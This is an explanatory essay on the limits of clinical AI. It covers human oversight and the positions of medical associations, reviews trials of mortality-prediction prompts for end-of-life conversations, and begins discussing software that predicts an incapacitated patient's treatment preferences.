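# Where clinical AI should stop: supporting roles and human limits in patient care

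## What it means to give clinical AI a supporting role

Clinical AI is software that uses artificial intelligence in the care of patients. Some programs look for patterns in scans, skin photographs or images of the retina. Clinical decision-support systems turn a patient's records into a risk score or a list of treatment options. Newer programs use large language models, which are trained on text and generate text, to write up consultations, summarise charts, draft letters or talk with patients directly. *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows* (2026), based on the American Medical Association's survey of US physicians, reports that 81 percent use AI in their practice, up from 38 percent in 2023. The most common uses are summarising medical research and documenting care.

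Hospitals, professional bodies and lawmakers mostly agree that clinical AI should assist clinicians and leave decisions to them. But this principle doesn't specify who reads the output, how long they have to read it, or what happens when the clinician and the software disagree. These gaps matter most when a decision involves a patient's dying, dignity or need for human company.

### The terms

Clinical AI has a *supporting role* when it informs, checks or prepares, while a named person makes the decision and answers for it. For example, a program that reads chest scans marks a shadow on the lung, and a radiologist examines the image alongside the patient's history, then writes and signs the diagnosis. If the hospital lets the program's finding trigger treatment without a clinician approving the individual case, the program becomes an *autonomous system*, even if its code hasn't changed.

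The hospital may also rule that only a physician can tell a patient the shadow is cancer. Telling the patient is then a *reserved task*, one that a rule or a design leaves to a human regardless of what the software could do. A system's *role statement* is the text that sets out what it is for, who uses it and what it must not do. This can be a product label, a maker's statement of intended use or a statute. *Enforcement* is whatever makes the role statement hold in practice. A maker can block certain outputs, a hospital can require a signature or have the radiologist read the image before she sees the program's marks, and a regulator can audit and fine. *Escalation* means that the system passes a case to a human because a rule, or its own uncertainty, requires it.

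*Human oversight* is a person's power to understand, correct, refuse or stop what a system does, with the time and knowledge to use that power. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026), a philosophical paper from the Lithuanian University of Health Sciences, reviews the articles on oversight in the European Union's AI Act. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to allow their human overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system. Article 26 requires the institution deploying the system, usually a hospital, to assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority.

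Omeljančiuk and colleagues think this falls short, because the Act treats oversight mainly as a feature of the product. A program can have a working override button in a hospital where pressing it requires extra tests and time that nobody has budgeted for. Oversight then becomes *nominal review*, human approval that goes into the record but adds little or no checking. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, also encourages nominal review, even where the clinician has time.

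The proposed alternative is "meaningful human control". The Act covers whether a system is safe to operate, while meaningful human control concerns whether its use is right for this patient, which only someone inside the encounter can judge. It has five requirements: clinical judgement takes precedence over the output, no one forces clinicians down an automated pathway, the system's outputs are traceable and explainable, patients know what part the system plays, and clinicians keep their authority, including a say in which tools they use. Giving clinical judgement precedence means that a clinician treats a risk score as evidence and may choose another course. She also reviews and corrects a machine-written note and remains its author.

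### Dignity and humanistic care

People who argue about AI and dignity often confuse two meanings of the word. The first is the worth that every patient has regardless of condition. Kant's rule against treating a human being merely as a means rests on this worth, and dementia, incontinence or coma cannot remove it. Neither can a machine. The second is treatment that respects that worth. Patients can be denied such treatment, for example when ward staff leave them uncovered or talk across them as if they were absent.

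A complaint that software violates dignity makes sense only as a complaint about how a patient is treated, so it can partly be checked. We can check whether anyone explained what was going on, whether anyone asked what the patient wanted, and whether she could refuse. The idea of unconditional worth explains why a patient who would never notice disrespect still has a claim to respect. That matters for patients who lack *decision-making capacity* (the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a choice about treatment) and for whom a *surrogate*, often a relative, decides.

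*Humanistic care* attends to the patient as a person, through presence, listening, touch, explanation and respect for values. The physician and ethicist Edmund Pellegrino, on whose work Omeljančiuk and colleagues build, held that clinical judgement answers three questions: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. Diagnostic tools have long helped with the first question, and AI now helps with the second. The third shows what humanistic care adds to correct treatment. A course of chemotherapy may follow from correct answers to the first two questions and still be a mistake for a woman who would rather spend her last good months at home. Humanistic care includes finding out what she wants. It also includes things a patient can expect even when they change no decision, such as someone staying in the room.

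There is little evidence on whether AI makes care more or less humanistic. *Artificial Intelligence in Patient-Centered Care and Macro-, Meso-, and Micro-Level Determinants* (Horvath and Lorincz, 2026) reports a thematic analysis of interviews with 20 people based in Hungary, including health-care leaders, clinicians, researchers, lawyers and industry consultants. It defines *dehumanisation* as a process, often unintended, that reduces people to objects, categories or data. The interviewees thought AI could make care more humanistic by cutting paperwork and making medical information clearer to patients, but could also dehumanise it by shortening consultations, reducing empathy and weakening clinicians' professional identity. The study identifies eight influences on whether AI humanises or dehumanises care at the level of policy and infrastructure, five at the level of the institution and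 seven at the level of individual clinicians and patients.

These are the impressions of experts picked for their knowledge of AI, and the groups interviewed did not include patients. The study cannot show how often either outcome occurs. Its most useful finding is probably that the same tool can lead to both. If software saves a physician ten minutes, her employer decides through scheduling whether she spends them with the patient in front of her or on one more appointment.

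### Three arguments for limits

The most practical argument for a supporting role is that machines make mistakes people fail to notice. A program trained on one group of patients can do badly on another, and a program that works in one hospital can fail in the next, where staff use it differently. The clinician cannot look inside the program to see why it gave its answer. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite work by Rosenbacke and colleagues on "false confirmation", in which the software's output matches a clinician's mistaken first impression and she stops looking. This was estimated to occur in 5 to 30 percent of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system were, and showing the software's reasoning did not meaningfully reduce it. Over time, clinicians who rely on the tool may also lose the skill to catch its errors, and trainees may never acquire it. In the AMA's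 survey, 88 percent of physicians were concerned about skill loss.

This argument is a weaker case for the supporting role than its proponents tend to assume. If people miss the machine's errors, having a person check its output fixes little, and requiring a signature may produce mostly nominal review. A clinician can send an AI-drafted reply to a patient after barely reading it. The argument instead favours any arrangement that exposes errors, such as an independent reading before the software's answer appears, or else keeping the software out.

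A different argument is that when harm occurs, someone has to explain the decision, defend or regret it, and bear the consequences, and only a person can do so. Omeljančiuk and colleagues hold that a moral agent must understand moral norms, act consciously and assume responsibility, that AI systems do none of these things, and that more data will not change this. They describe a "responsibility gap" in which a clinician relies on a system whose workings nobody can reconstruct, yet remains accountable for an outcome she could not foresee or control. One objection is that medicine has always spread responsibility across teams, consultants and protocols. They reply that each member of a team can in principle account for his part and colleagues can question him about it, but they cannot question an opaque system in a comparable way.

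The argument's weak step is the inference from "someone must answer" to "someone must approve each case". An implanted defibrillator delivers a shock without a cardiologist's approval, and the manufacturer, the implanting physician and the hospital answer for the device. An autonomous system might meet the argument's requirement in the same way, provided that whoever answers for it can explain what went wrong and has the power to fix it. The argument does rule out a system for which nobody answers. It also counts against a supporting role in which the clinician signs for outputs she had no real chance to check, since it is hard to justify blaming someone for a recommendation she could not have refused.

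The value of some acts depends on who performs them. A letter of condolence, however well written, loses something when the recipient learns that no person wrote it. Telling a man that he is dying, sitting with him afterwards or washing him may be such acts. Omeljančiuk and colleagues draw on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom the face of a suffering person makes a demand that one cannot decline. They argue that software can process the signs of suffering but cannot receive them as a demand, so a patient who confides in it has entrusted himself to no one. In their view, handing this part of care to a machine could amount to negligence that violates dignity.

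That argument applies to only a small part of clinical work. Most of the work is more like measuring potassium than caring for a dying patient, and nobody values a potassium result more because a human measured it. The argument also assumes that the human is paying attention to the patient. Horvath and Lorincz note that clinicians sometimes treat patients as objects to protect themselves from constant exposure to suffering, and they did so long before AI. Omeljančiuk and colleagues grant that some patients may find a chatbot more empathic than a clinician, but they regard the resulting trust as an illusion. Yet a patient who likes talking to software, and knows that it is software, is not mistaken about what it is. For her, the argument supports a right to human care, which she may decline, but banning the machine would require a further reason.

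Better software would undo only the argument from unnoticed error. A false confirmation requires the clinician and the software to be wrong together, so it becomes rarer as the software improves. If the software alone made fewer serious errors on the patients in question than a clinician using it, unnoticed error would become a reason to remove the clinician. Even then, a hospital would need people who can work when the system is down. The other two arguments do not depend on error rates. A program that fails once in a million cases still cannot take responsibility for that failure, and however fluent its condolences become, no person is offering them. Omeljančiuk and colleagues sensibly argue that proven accuracy creates a duty to consult the tool but not to defer to it.

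Anyone who proposes a limit on clinical AI should state the reason for it, because the reason determines what evidence would justify lifting the limit. If the reason is that the AI makes errors, the proposal should include a test that the AI could pass to have the limit lifted.

### The case against limits

The boldest recent statement of the opposing view appeared in *JAMA* in August 2026. University of Pennsylvania researchers in medical ethics and health policy wrote it with Neal Khosla, who heads the company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla, founder of the investment firm Khosla Ventures. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), they hold that generative AI equals or beats physicians at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians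 amid rapid tech progress* quotes their stronger claim that in such cognitive work, AI alone will probably outperform both physicians alone and physicians working with AI. They expect the gap to widen as models improve and physicians lose skill, and they think AI could be ready for perhaps many clinical workflows by 2030.

This is a forecast, and two of the people who made it run businesses that could profit if it came true. It still deserves an answer because it raises the opposite worry to unnoticed error, that clinicians reviewing a good system's output could make it worse by adding mistakes. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, replied that performing a diagnostic test does not amount to practising medicine, which he called an art. In that reply he did not rebut the accuracy claim but defended physicians for their judgement and human value, which is a stronger defence.

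Omeljančiuk and colleagues describe how clinicians err. They have limited working memory and forget things. Under pressure, they fix on a first impression, give too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind, and settle on a diagnosis too soon. A fair test of clinical AI compares it with the clinician the patient would actually see, working under ordinary conditions.

For many patients, the realistic alternative to AI is no clinician at all, so limits on AI have a drawback. A rule that reserves a task for physicians helps only patients who can reach one. TechTarget's *AMA urges greater oversight of AI mental health chatbots* reports that the AMA, in letters to Congress, accepted that AI could widen access but asked for a statutory bar on chatbots that diagnose or treat mental health conditions. The article also calls it alarming that 58 percent of Americans who used AI for mental health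 care did not follow up with a provider. Perhaps the chatbot kept those people from care they needed, or perhaps they had no provider to follow up with or had already got what they came for. The figure doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and each would justify a different rule.

A patient may also prefer AI because it answers at night, the subject is embarrassing, or their last consultation lasted six minutes. Polling somewhat favours human involvement. *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026), from the American health-policy organisation KFF, reports that more adults are open to AI in health care if a human conducts a final review. But respondents to such a question are comparing AI with and without a reviewer, a choice that someone with no doctor does not have. Physicians also have a stake, since limits written by their associations tend to preserve work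 for physicians.

This is an argument against blanket bans, especially where nobody has checked that the human alternative exists. Someone must still answer for each decision, and the argument doesn't apply to the acts that patients want from a person.

### What two medical associations require

The World Medical Association (WMA), an international federation of national medical associations, adopted a new statement on AI, WMA (2025), in Porto in October 2025 to replace WMA (2019). The WMA prefers the term "augmented intelligence", meaning AI designed to support human capabilities. The statement's central rule, "physician-in-the-loop", requires a licensed physician, not just any user, to review AI outputs and keep final authority over them before they affect care. The WMA says final responsibility for diagnosis and therapy must always lie with the physician, but it also wants developers and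 health-care organisations to carry a proportionate share of the liability.

Taken literally, the rule excludes autonomous systems. Yet the preamble allows AI to perform some specific, well-defined tasks independently, "always under human accountability". The WMA does not name those tasks or explain how they fit with physician review of every output, so the text can be used to support either permitting or forbidding an autonomous system.

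The statement is more definite about what patients may ask for:

- Patients should, where feasible, be able to refuse AI-mediated interventions and request an assessment by humans only. Where AI is too deeply built into the service for that, the WMA asks that their data stay anonymous, which protects privacy but gives nothing to a patient who wanted a person.
- They may dispute an AI recommendation and seek redress, including when an insurer used the AI to decide on coverage.
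- Patients with reduced decision-making capacity should have consent procedures fitted to them.

The WMA wants physicians to practice regularly without the AI system and to have documented procedures for when it fails. It also asks hospitals to track AI recommendations against final decisions, which is one of the few ways to detect when human review is only nominal. The WMA cannot compel any of this, so the statement takes effect only where national associations, hospitals and legislatures adopt its terms.

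The AMA developed its position over several months of 2026. At the annual meeting in June, its delegates adopted the principle that AI should serve, in the AMA's words, as "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker". They opposed letting autonomous or semi-autonomous systems replace physician review in insurers' coverage decisions. They also called for annual reviews of AI-driven review tools, with further audits whenever a model, its training data or the clinical guidelines change significantly. The AMA also holds that AI can augment physicians but cannot hold a physician's licence, and that nobody should call it "doctor".

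A rule about professional titles keeps patients from being misled about whom they are dealing with, but it doesn't reserve any task for humans, because a program under another name can do the same things. Licensing goes further because a licence is a state's permission to practise, which the state can take away. Withholding licences from software keeps that permission with people whom a medical board can discipline. A state can still authorise software in another way, as Utah has with its pilot of autonomous prescribing. Responding to the pilot, Whyte said that patients must be able to trust that such technologies are safe, effective and "subject to meaningful oversight" (Henry, 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*).

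Other AMA documents from the same autumn are less categorical. In October the association issued a framework for agentic AI, systems that carry out clinical functions with some independence. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, quotes its central principle, that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence". Users of the framework ask what function the AI performs, what the evidence and risks are, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who is accountable. That is a sound way to handle limits that are justified by the risk of error. It is harder to reconcile with a flat refusal to license AI, which no amount of evidence would reverse. The two are compatible if the AMA means that software may earn tasks but never the standing of a physician. A separate framework that the AMA wrote with the Digital Medicine Society suggests this reading.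 Its stated aim is to strengthen what patients rely on physicians for, without preserving every task physicians now perform.

NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that AMA delegates voted on November 9 to seek laws that protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation, and that place liability on the vendor, manufacturer or distributor when a defective product harms a patient. Protecting refusal helps make oversight meaningful, because clinicians have little power to override software if they risk a lawsuit each time they do. By seeking vendor liability, the AMA acknowledges that parties other than the physician can be responsible for a machine's errors.

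AMA policy does not bind hospitals or developers, but legislatures can set binding rules. According to KFF, eight US states restricted insurers in 2026 from relying solely on AI to deny or reduce coverage. California enacted a law requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI.

### Five questions for any case

A role statement can be strict on paper and empty in use, or loosely worded and well enforced. Five questions bring out the difference:

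- What may the system do? The answer should name the task, the patients and the setting, since "supports clinicians" fits almost anything.
- Which tasks stay with people, and with which people: a physician, any licensed professional, a relative?
- How does the role statement express the limit, and whom does it bind?
- What enforces the limit when staff are busy and the software is usually right?
- What did testing show, about the human review as well as about the software?

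## Mortality predictions that prompt a conversation about dying

Most people with cancer die without a documented conversation about what they want from treatment as death approaches. In a *serious illness conversation*, a clinician follows a structured guide to ask what the patient understands about her illness, what matters most to her, and what she would be willing to go through for more time. Clinicians put these conversations off partly because they misjudge who is dying. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that oncologists correctly identify fewer than half of the patients who will die within six to twelve months.

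Some US hospitals therefore use software to pick out patients by estimating each one's risk of dying in the coming months. A clinician gets a prompt to consider a conversation about dying with those at highest risk, but the conversation itself is reserved for the clinician.

### From the record to the bedside

Manz and colleagues tested such a system in the University of Pennsylvania's cancer clinics. Every Thursday morning, the software estimated the risk of death within 180 days for each patient due in clinic the following week. It used demographic details, other illnesses, laboratory results and some heart-tracing data, according to *Oncologist phenotypes and associations with response to a machine learning-based intervention*, a later analysis of the trial. Each clinician could open a list of up to six patients with the highest estimated risk, excluding anyone below 10 percent. The list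 described them as patients "who may benefit from" a serious illness conversation.

Unless the clinician ticked a box to stop the reminder for a patient, she got a text message on the morning of the appointment suggesting that she consider the conversation. She decided for herself whether to raise the subject, how much to say about prognosis, and whether to wait until the patient's daughter could be in the room. A weekly email also showed her how many of these conversations she had held in the past four weeks and how she compared with her colleagues.

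Each day, a model estimates every inpatient's risk of dying within a year on Stanford's general medicine wards. If the estimate passes 25 percent, a flag appears in a column of the electronic record headed "Recommended for Advance Care Planning", which means working out and recording what care a patient would want. Nurses, therapists and social workers see the same flag as the physician. *Using AI to Empower Collaborative Team Workflows* (Li, Smith and colleagues, 2022) explains that these staff often hadn't felt able to act when they and the physician disagreed about how ill a patient was. The flag gave them grounds to start the planning, and the team was to follow the same steps for every flagged patient, whether or not its members believed the prediction.

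Stanford's cancer clinics reserve the conversation for people. Trained lay "care coaches" phone patients and go through every part of the conversation guide except prognosis, the hardest part, which they leave to the clinician.

### Keeping the model out of the decision

The cap of six names exists because clinicians stop reading alerts that come too often. Ravi Parikh, the oncologist who led the Pennsylvania project, said his team "didn't want clinicians getting fed up" with texts and emails, according to Freethink's *End-of-life AI*. But the cap also means that a clinician with ten patients above the 10 percent floor gets no prompt about four of them.

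The opt-out lets a clinician act on things the record doesn't contain. She may know that the patient had this conversation with his family doctor last week, or that his wife has just died. The opt-out is also a persuasion technique, because people tend to leave defaults alone. Manz and colleagues suspect that the default reminder was the most effective part of their system. But if a Pennsylvania clinician does nothing, the system only sends her a reminder.

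*Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell et al., 2025) describes a programme in Tennessee that treats a clinician's silence as approval. It uses a simple points score, with no machine learning, to pick out patients for palliative care, which treats symptoms and distress alongside the cancer treatment. The clinician is notified, and if she doesn't opt out within 48 hours, a nurse phones the patient and offers a visit. Clinicians let 265 of 296 referrals through, and 166 of those patients agreed to a visit. Nobody can tell how many of the 265 referrals the clinicians had actually considered. Because the call goes ahead by default, the programme comes close to being an autonomous system. It seems acceptable mainly because the result is an offer of extra care, made by a person, which the patient can turn down.

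Stanford's wards go furthest in separating prediction from decision, because staff there see the flag but not the probability behind it. "We don't think the probability is accurate enough," the Stanford physician Ron Li told Robbins (2020), in *An experiment in end-of-life care*, and he doubted that clinicians could interpret it properly. Li and colleagues add that nobody had optimised the model for *calibration*. In a well-calibrated model, about 30 of every 100 patients given a 30 percent risk die. A model can rank patients well even when its probabilities are wrong, and ranking is enough for choosing whom to talk to. Hiding the number also helps keep the prediction out of treatment decisions. A physician who sees "82 percent" may use it when deciding about a ventilator, whereas a flag that recommends planning gives her little information for that decision.

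Stanford Medicine's *Use of Machine Learning, EHR Design and Reporting to Increase Advance Care* (2023) describes a different choice at Stanford's cancer clinics, where weekly emails sorted patients with metastatic cancer into bands of predicted survival, the shortest being zero to six months. The hospital taught clinicians about the model's limitations and advised them not to use it for treatment decisions. This advice clearly defines the model's role, but it works only if clinicians follow it.

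The case against hiding the prediction from clinicians is weak, because there is little sign that they make better decisions when they see it. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, gave 51 oncologists three invented cases of advanced lung cancer, first without and then with a survival estimate from a hypothetical algorithm. Without the algorithm's estimate, 55 percent of the oncologists' own estimates were accurate. Seeing it raised that share by about 21 percentage points but hardly changed their recommendations about advance care planning and palliative care.

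Even the gain in accuracy means less than it seems to. The researchers built the algorithm's estimates around the same prognostic index they used as the right answer, so the result mostly shows that oncologists shift their estimates towards a number they are shown. Presumably they would also shift towards a wrong number, which is a good reason to hide one that may be badly calibrated.

Trials with real patients have had similar results. 2 Minute Medicine's *Provision of 1-year mortality data for patients hospitalized with heart failure* summarises a trial with 3,124 patients in which clinicians in one group saw each patient's estimated risk of dying within a year. The 30-day readmission rate was 38.9 percent in that group and 39.3 percent in the other. ReachMD reports a randomised trial in an emergency department in which better mortality prediction had no detectable benefit, though the trial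 was too small to be conclusive about most clinical outcomes.

### What the trials found

The Pennsylvania trial used a stepped-wedge design. All the clinics began with usual care, then switched to the new system a few at a time, in random order, every four weeks. This let the researchers compare clinics with and without the system while accounting for changes over time. The trial ran from June to November 2019 in nine clinics, with 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. Among visits by high-risk patients, the share with a recorded serious illness conversation rose from 3.6 to 15.2 percent. Because the trial tested the whole package together, its results can't separate the effect of the model from the effects of the reminders and the comparison with colleagues.

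Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, followed the clinics for 40 weeks, bringing the trial to 20,506 patients. The increase in conversations mostly lasted, with 13.5 percent of high-risk visits leading to one, compared with 3.4 percent under usual care. (They describe weekly lists of "6 or more" visits, which appears to conflict with the first report's cap of six.) Among patients who died, the share who had received chemotherapy or similar drugs in their last two weeks fell from 10.4 to 7.5 percent.

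That last result is weaker evidence than the rise in conversations, though people often cite it as proof that the prompts improve care near death. The usual-care figure is based on 24 patients. Statistical adjustment turned a modest raw difference into a very large one (an odds ratio of 0.25), and an estimate that depends this heavily on adjustment deserves caution. Among patients the model rated high-risk, the rate fell from 8.3 to 7.2 percent, which was not statistically significant. Deaths in hospital, intensive care in the last month of life and use of hospice did not change. The researchers did not measure patients' mood or quality of life.

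By 2021 the reminders were routine at Pennsylvania, and Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, tested whether adding to them would help 4,450 patients whom a model had identified as likely to die soon. With reminders alone, 11.2 percent had a recorded conversation within six months. Neither comparing clinicians with their colleagues nor sending patients a short questionnaire raised the rate by itself, but the two together raised it to 14.1 percent. More than 80 percent of the patients still had no recorded conversation.

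Two randomised trials published in 2025 extended the method to other settings. *Impact of Prognostic Notifications on Inpatient Advance Care Planning* (Ma, Kilpatrick and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 70 hospital physicians at Duke University, half of whom were randomly assigned to receive an email and a page about inpatients at high risk of death. The notified physicians documented a planning conversation with 34.7 percent of such patients, compared with 19.6 percent for the others. For conversations by any clinician, the figures were 52.8 and 42.8 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the effect may therefore have been a change in who held the conversation, not in whether one took place. That could still help patients if the physician in charge is the right person to hold it, but it is a smaller achievement than adding conversations for patients who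 would otherwise have had none.

The Tennessee trial covered 562 patients with advanced cancer in 15 community clinics. In the default-referral clinics, 44 percent of patients saw a palliative care specialist within 12 weeks, compared with 8 percent in the other clinics. Among patients who died, 6.5 percent in the default-referral clinics received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 16.1 percent in the others, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Quality of life and patients' sense of being heard did not differ between the groups, but fewer than 80 people completed the final surveys.

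The trials show that prompts lead to more recorded conversations, but not that patients feel better as a result or get care that fits their wishes more closely. A 2026 scoping review, *Exploring the application of Artificial Intelligence in palliative care*, identifies three randomised trials in which an AI-based programme beat usual care, and notes that studies reporting accurate models rarely link that accuracy to any change in care.

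### Why the score justifies a conversation but not stopping treatment

Freethink reports that 45 percent of the patients the Pennsylvania model rated high-risk died within six months, compared with 3 percent of those it rated low-risk. In the later follow-up, 35.2 percent of high-risk patients had died by the end of the study. Even by the higher figure, 55 of every 100 high-risk patients lived longer than six months.

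Whether that is accurate enough depends on what the clinician does with the prediction. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged patient dies within six months, *B* the benefit of some action to a patient who will die, and *H* its harm to a patient who will not. On average the action does more good than harm if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, so *B* must be more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times *H*. That multiple is 55/45, or about 1.2, when *p* is 45 percent, and 9 when *p* is 10 percent, Pennsylvania's floor.

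A conversation can pass this test even at the 45 percent floor, where 55 of every 100 patients predicted to die would live. Those 55 have perhaps half an hour of upsetting discussion, and they may benefit from it too, since Manz and colleagues consider these conversations appropriate at any stage of cancer. The other 45 get the chance to choose how to spend their last months. Withdrawing treatment fails the test at 45 percent because it could kill some of the patients who would have lived, while the benefit to the others is relief from the burdens of treatment in the time they have left.

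A better model would raise *p*, and at 95 percent the calculation might start to favour withdrawing treatment. The score would still be the wrong basis for that decision, because it estimates how likely a patient is to die given roughly the care that similar patients received in the past, not how much the treatment helps. A man with a 45 percent risk of death on treatment might have a 90 percent risk without it. If hospitals withdrew treatment because of high scores, more of the flagged patients would die, and those deaths would seem to confirm the model's predictions.

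The calculation also leaves out what the patient wants. In the trial by Takvorian and colleagues, 62 percent of the 1,166 high-risk patients who answered the questionnaire were willing to go through "everything" for the possibility of living longer. Clinicians can't identify those patients from a mortality score, so they have to ask.

### Which parts clinicians would hand over

Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Efficiency and Empathy*, interviewed nine physicians and two nurses from US emergency departments, where a clinician may have minutes to decide whether to put a stranger on a ventilator. They divide the serious illness conversation into four stages and looked at where AI might help in each:

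- *Identification* means recognising which patients need the conversation. Mortality models are already available for this.
- *Preparation* means finding out about the patient's illness and any wishes already on record, which may be scattered across many notes. Clinicians wanted software to pull this together.
- *Conduction* is the conversation itself. Clinicians were interested in some live support, since they lacked guidance on what to say, but they worried about losing human connection and their own autonomy.
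- *Documentation* means writing it up afterwards, which they found burdensome and wanted to automate.

Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping the AI "ambient and peripheral", available when the clinician wants it and otherwise out of the way. A supporting role is hardest to maintain in the third stage. A clinician who reads suggested questions off a screen is still the one speaking, but the patient may see the clinician looking away from her while they discuss her death. The interviewees were mostly imagining such tools, as only two had used any automated tool for these conversations, and only for transcription.

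Palliative care staff favor a similar limit. Ahmad, Mason and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on AI in Palliative Care*, interviewed six staff at one English hospice in 2022. The staff welcomed software that could search records for people who need palliative care, but worried about confidentiality, bias and AI replacing human contact. One wanted clinicians to confirm each finding the software presented. Because the sample was so small and most participants had never used AI at work, the study is better evidence of what concerns hospice staff than of how common those concerns are.

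A larger group, 45 palliative care providers at four US academic centres, described AI prognosis as a form of "screening", according to *Ethicists Expect Difficult Questions on AI Tools to Come Up During Consults* (Kusterbeck, 2025). The comparison is a good one, because a suspicious mammogram also needs a follow-up test, a biopsy, before anyone operates. For an AI prognosis, the follow-up is a clinician's own assessment and a talk with the patient. Screening programmes also take staff time that could go to other patients. The researchers who ran the interviews list this opportunity cost among their four principles for using the tools, along with good evidence, fair distribution of costs and benefits, and respect for persons and their dignity.

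Other clinicians' preferences are less reassuring. The 25 hospital physicians in *From Algorithm to Action* valued models that matched their bedside intuition. But a score that matches a physician's own judgment gives her no new reason to act, and if both are wrong, it encourages automation bias.

### Labels, consent and missed patients

A flag meant to prompt a conversation about dying could become a label on the patient. Mokhtari-Dizaji, in *Forecasting Mortality*, warns that a risk score in the chart can shape how clinicians see the patient. A junior doctor called to a flagged patient at night might be a little slower to ring intensive care, without deciding to do less. Stanford's design increases this risk by showing the flag to the whole team, but reduces it by wording the flag as a recommended action and leaving out the predicted odds of death.

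The trials are somewhat reassuring. In Tennessee, 31.1 percent of patients in the default-referral clinics died within 24 weeks, compared with 32.7 percent in the others. But a trial of that size could miss a modest harm, and its prompt led to extra care. The fall in late chemotherapy could mean either that patients chose to stop or that clinicians gave up on them. A hospital could test for labelling by comparing patients just above the threshold with those just below it, who are almost equally ill but aren't flagged.

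The consent objection is that patients are rarely told that software has scored them. Review boards waived consent for the Pennsylvania and Tennessee trials because they judged the risk to be minimal. Benjamin Collins of Vanderbilt University Medical Center told Kusterbeck that, outside surgery and research, hospitals can use an FDA-approved AI tool without informed consent. One reply to the objection is that doctors have always privately estimated how long a patient has left, and nobody expects them to ask permission. Another is that telling a patient "a computer listed you as likely to die" is a terrible way to open the subject and takes away the patient's choice about how much to hear.

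These replies justify care over timing and wording, but not secrecy. A patient who has never heard of the score can't ask for the humans-only assessment that the World Medical Association wants offered where feasible. Most patients also don't seem to want protection from information. In the trial by Takvorian and colleagues, 88 percent of those who answered the questionnaire wanted "all the details" from their care team, and only eight of the 2,267 patients assigned to receive it reported concerns. A clinic could tell all its patients that software helps decide whom to approach about planning, and answer honestly when someone asks about her own case.

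The model will also miss people, and may miss more of them in some groups. During the longer Pennsylvania study, 1,417 patients died, and the model had not rated 622 of them high-risk. In *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022) report an audit of two models at Stanford that took 115 hours of staff time. It found that both models identified a smaller share of the high-risk patients among Hispanic or Latino men whose record gave their race as "Other". The audit defined high-risk patients by whether a clinician would be surprised if they died within a year or two, so it would not reveal a bias that clinicians share with the models. The lower detection rate among these men is hard to reconcile with Stanford Medicine's claim that its model predicts survival without the unconscious bias found in human assessment. A model can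 also flag too many patients. On the cancer wards, one of the two Stanford models flagged 75 percent of patients, which does little to help staff decide whom to see first.

The prompts do fairly well when compared with clinicians choosing unaided, which is the fair comparison. In Pennsylvania, they had a larger effect for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. The rate of conversations with these patients rose from 0.9 to 5.2 percent of visits. Manz and colleagues suggest that the algorithm may have countered clinicians' biases. If the model misses a patient, her clinician gets no prompt but can still raise the subject. Among patients below the risk threshold, the rate of conversations rose from 0.9 to 3.0 percent, perhaps because clinicians had got used to thinking about who might be dying.

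## Software that predicts what an unconscious patient would want

A prompt to talk about dying helps only while the patient can still talk, and most patients can't by the time the gravest decisions come up. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* cites US figures showing that at least 70 percent of deaths in intensive care follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, but that only about 5 percent of patients can make that decision themselves. A surrogate, usually a relative, has to make it for the others.

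In many Western countries the surrogate applies three standards in order. If the patient wrote an *advance directive*, a document setting out the treatment she would want, the surrogate follows it. If she didn't write one, or it doesn't cover what has happened, the surrogate uses *substituted judgment*, which means deciding as she would have. If nobody knows enough about her to do that, the surrogate chooses whatever seems best for her.

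*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates substituted judgment into the question of what the patient would choose in her present circumstances if she were able to, and the moral claim that other people should follow that choice. Several groups of researchers now want to use software to help answer the question, because relatives often get it wrong.

### How often relatives get it right

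Researchers test surrogates with imagined cases because an unconscious patient can't confirm whether a surrogate's answer is right. They might ask a woman whether she would want a ventilator if a stroke left her in a coma, and separately ask her husband to guess what she said. In 2006, Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 such studies in a review they also describe in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* The review covered 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers. More than 90 percent of the scenarios concerned treatment needed to keep the patient alive.

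Surrogates correctly guessed what patients would want 68 percent of the time. According to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than those assigned by law, and discussing treatment beforehand made no significant difference. The second finding is surprising, and some studies contradict it. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review, found a median accuracy of 71 percent and includes a 1994 study that linked prior discussion to markedly better guesses. In a 1997 study, surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about her values.

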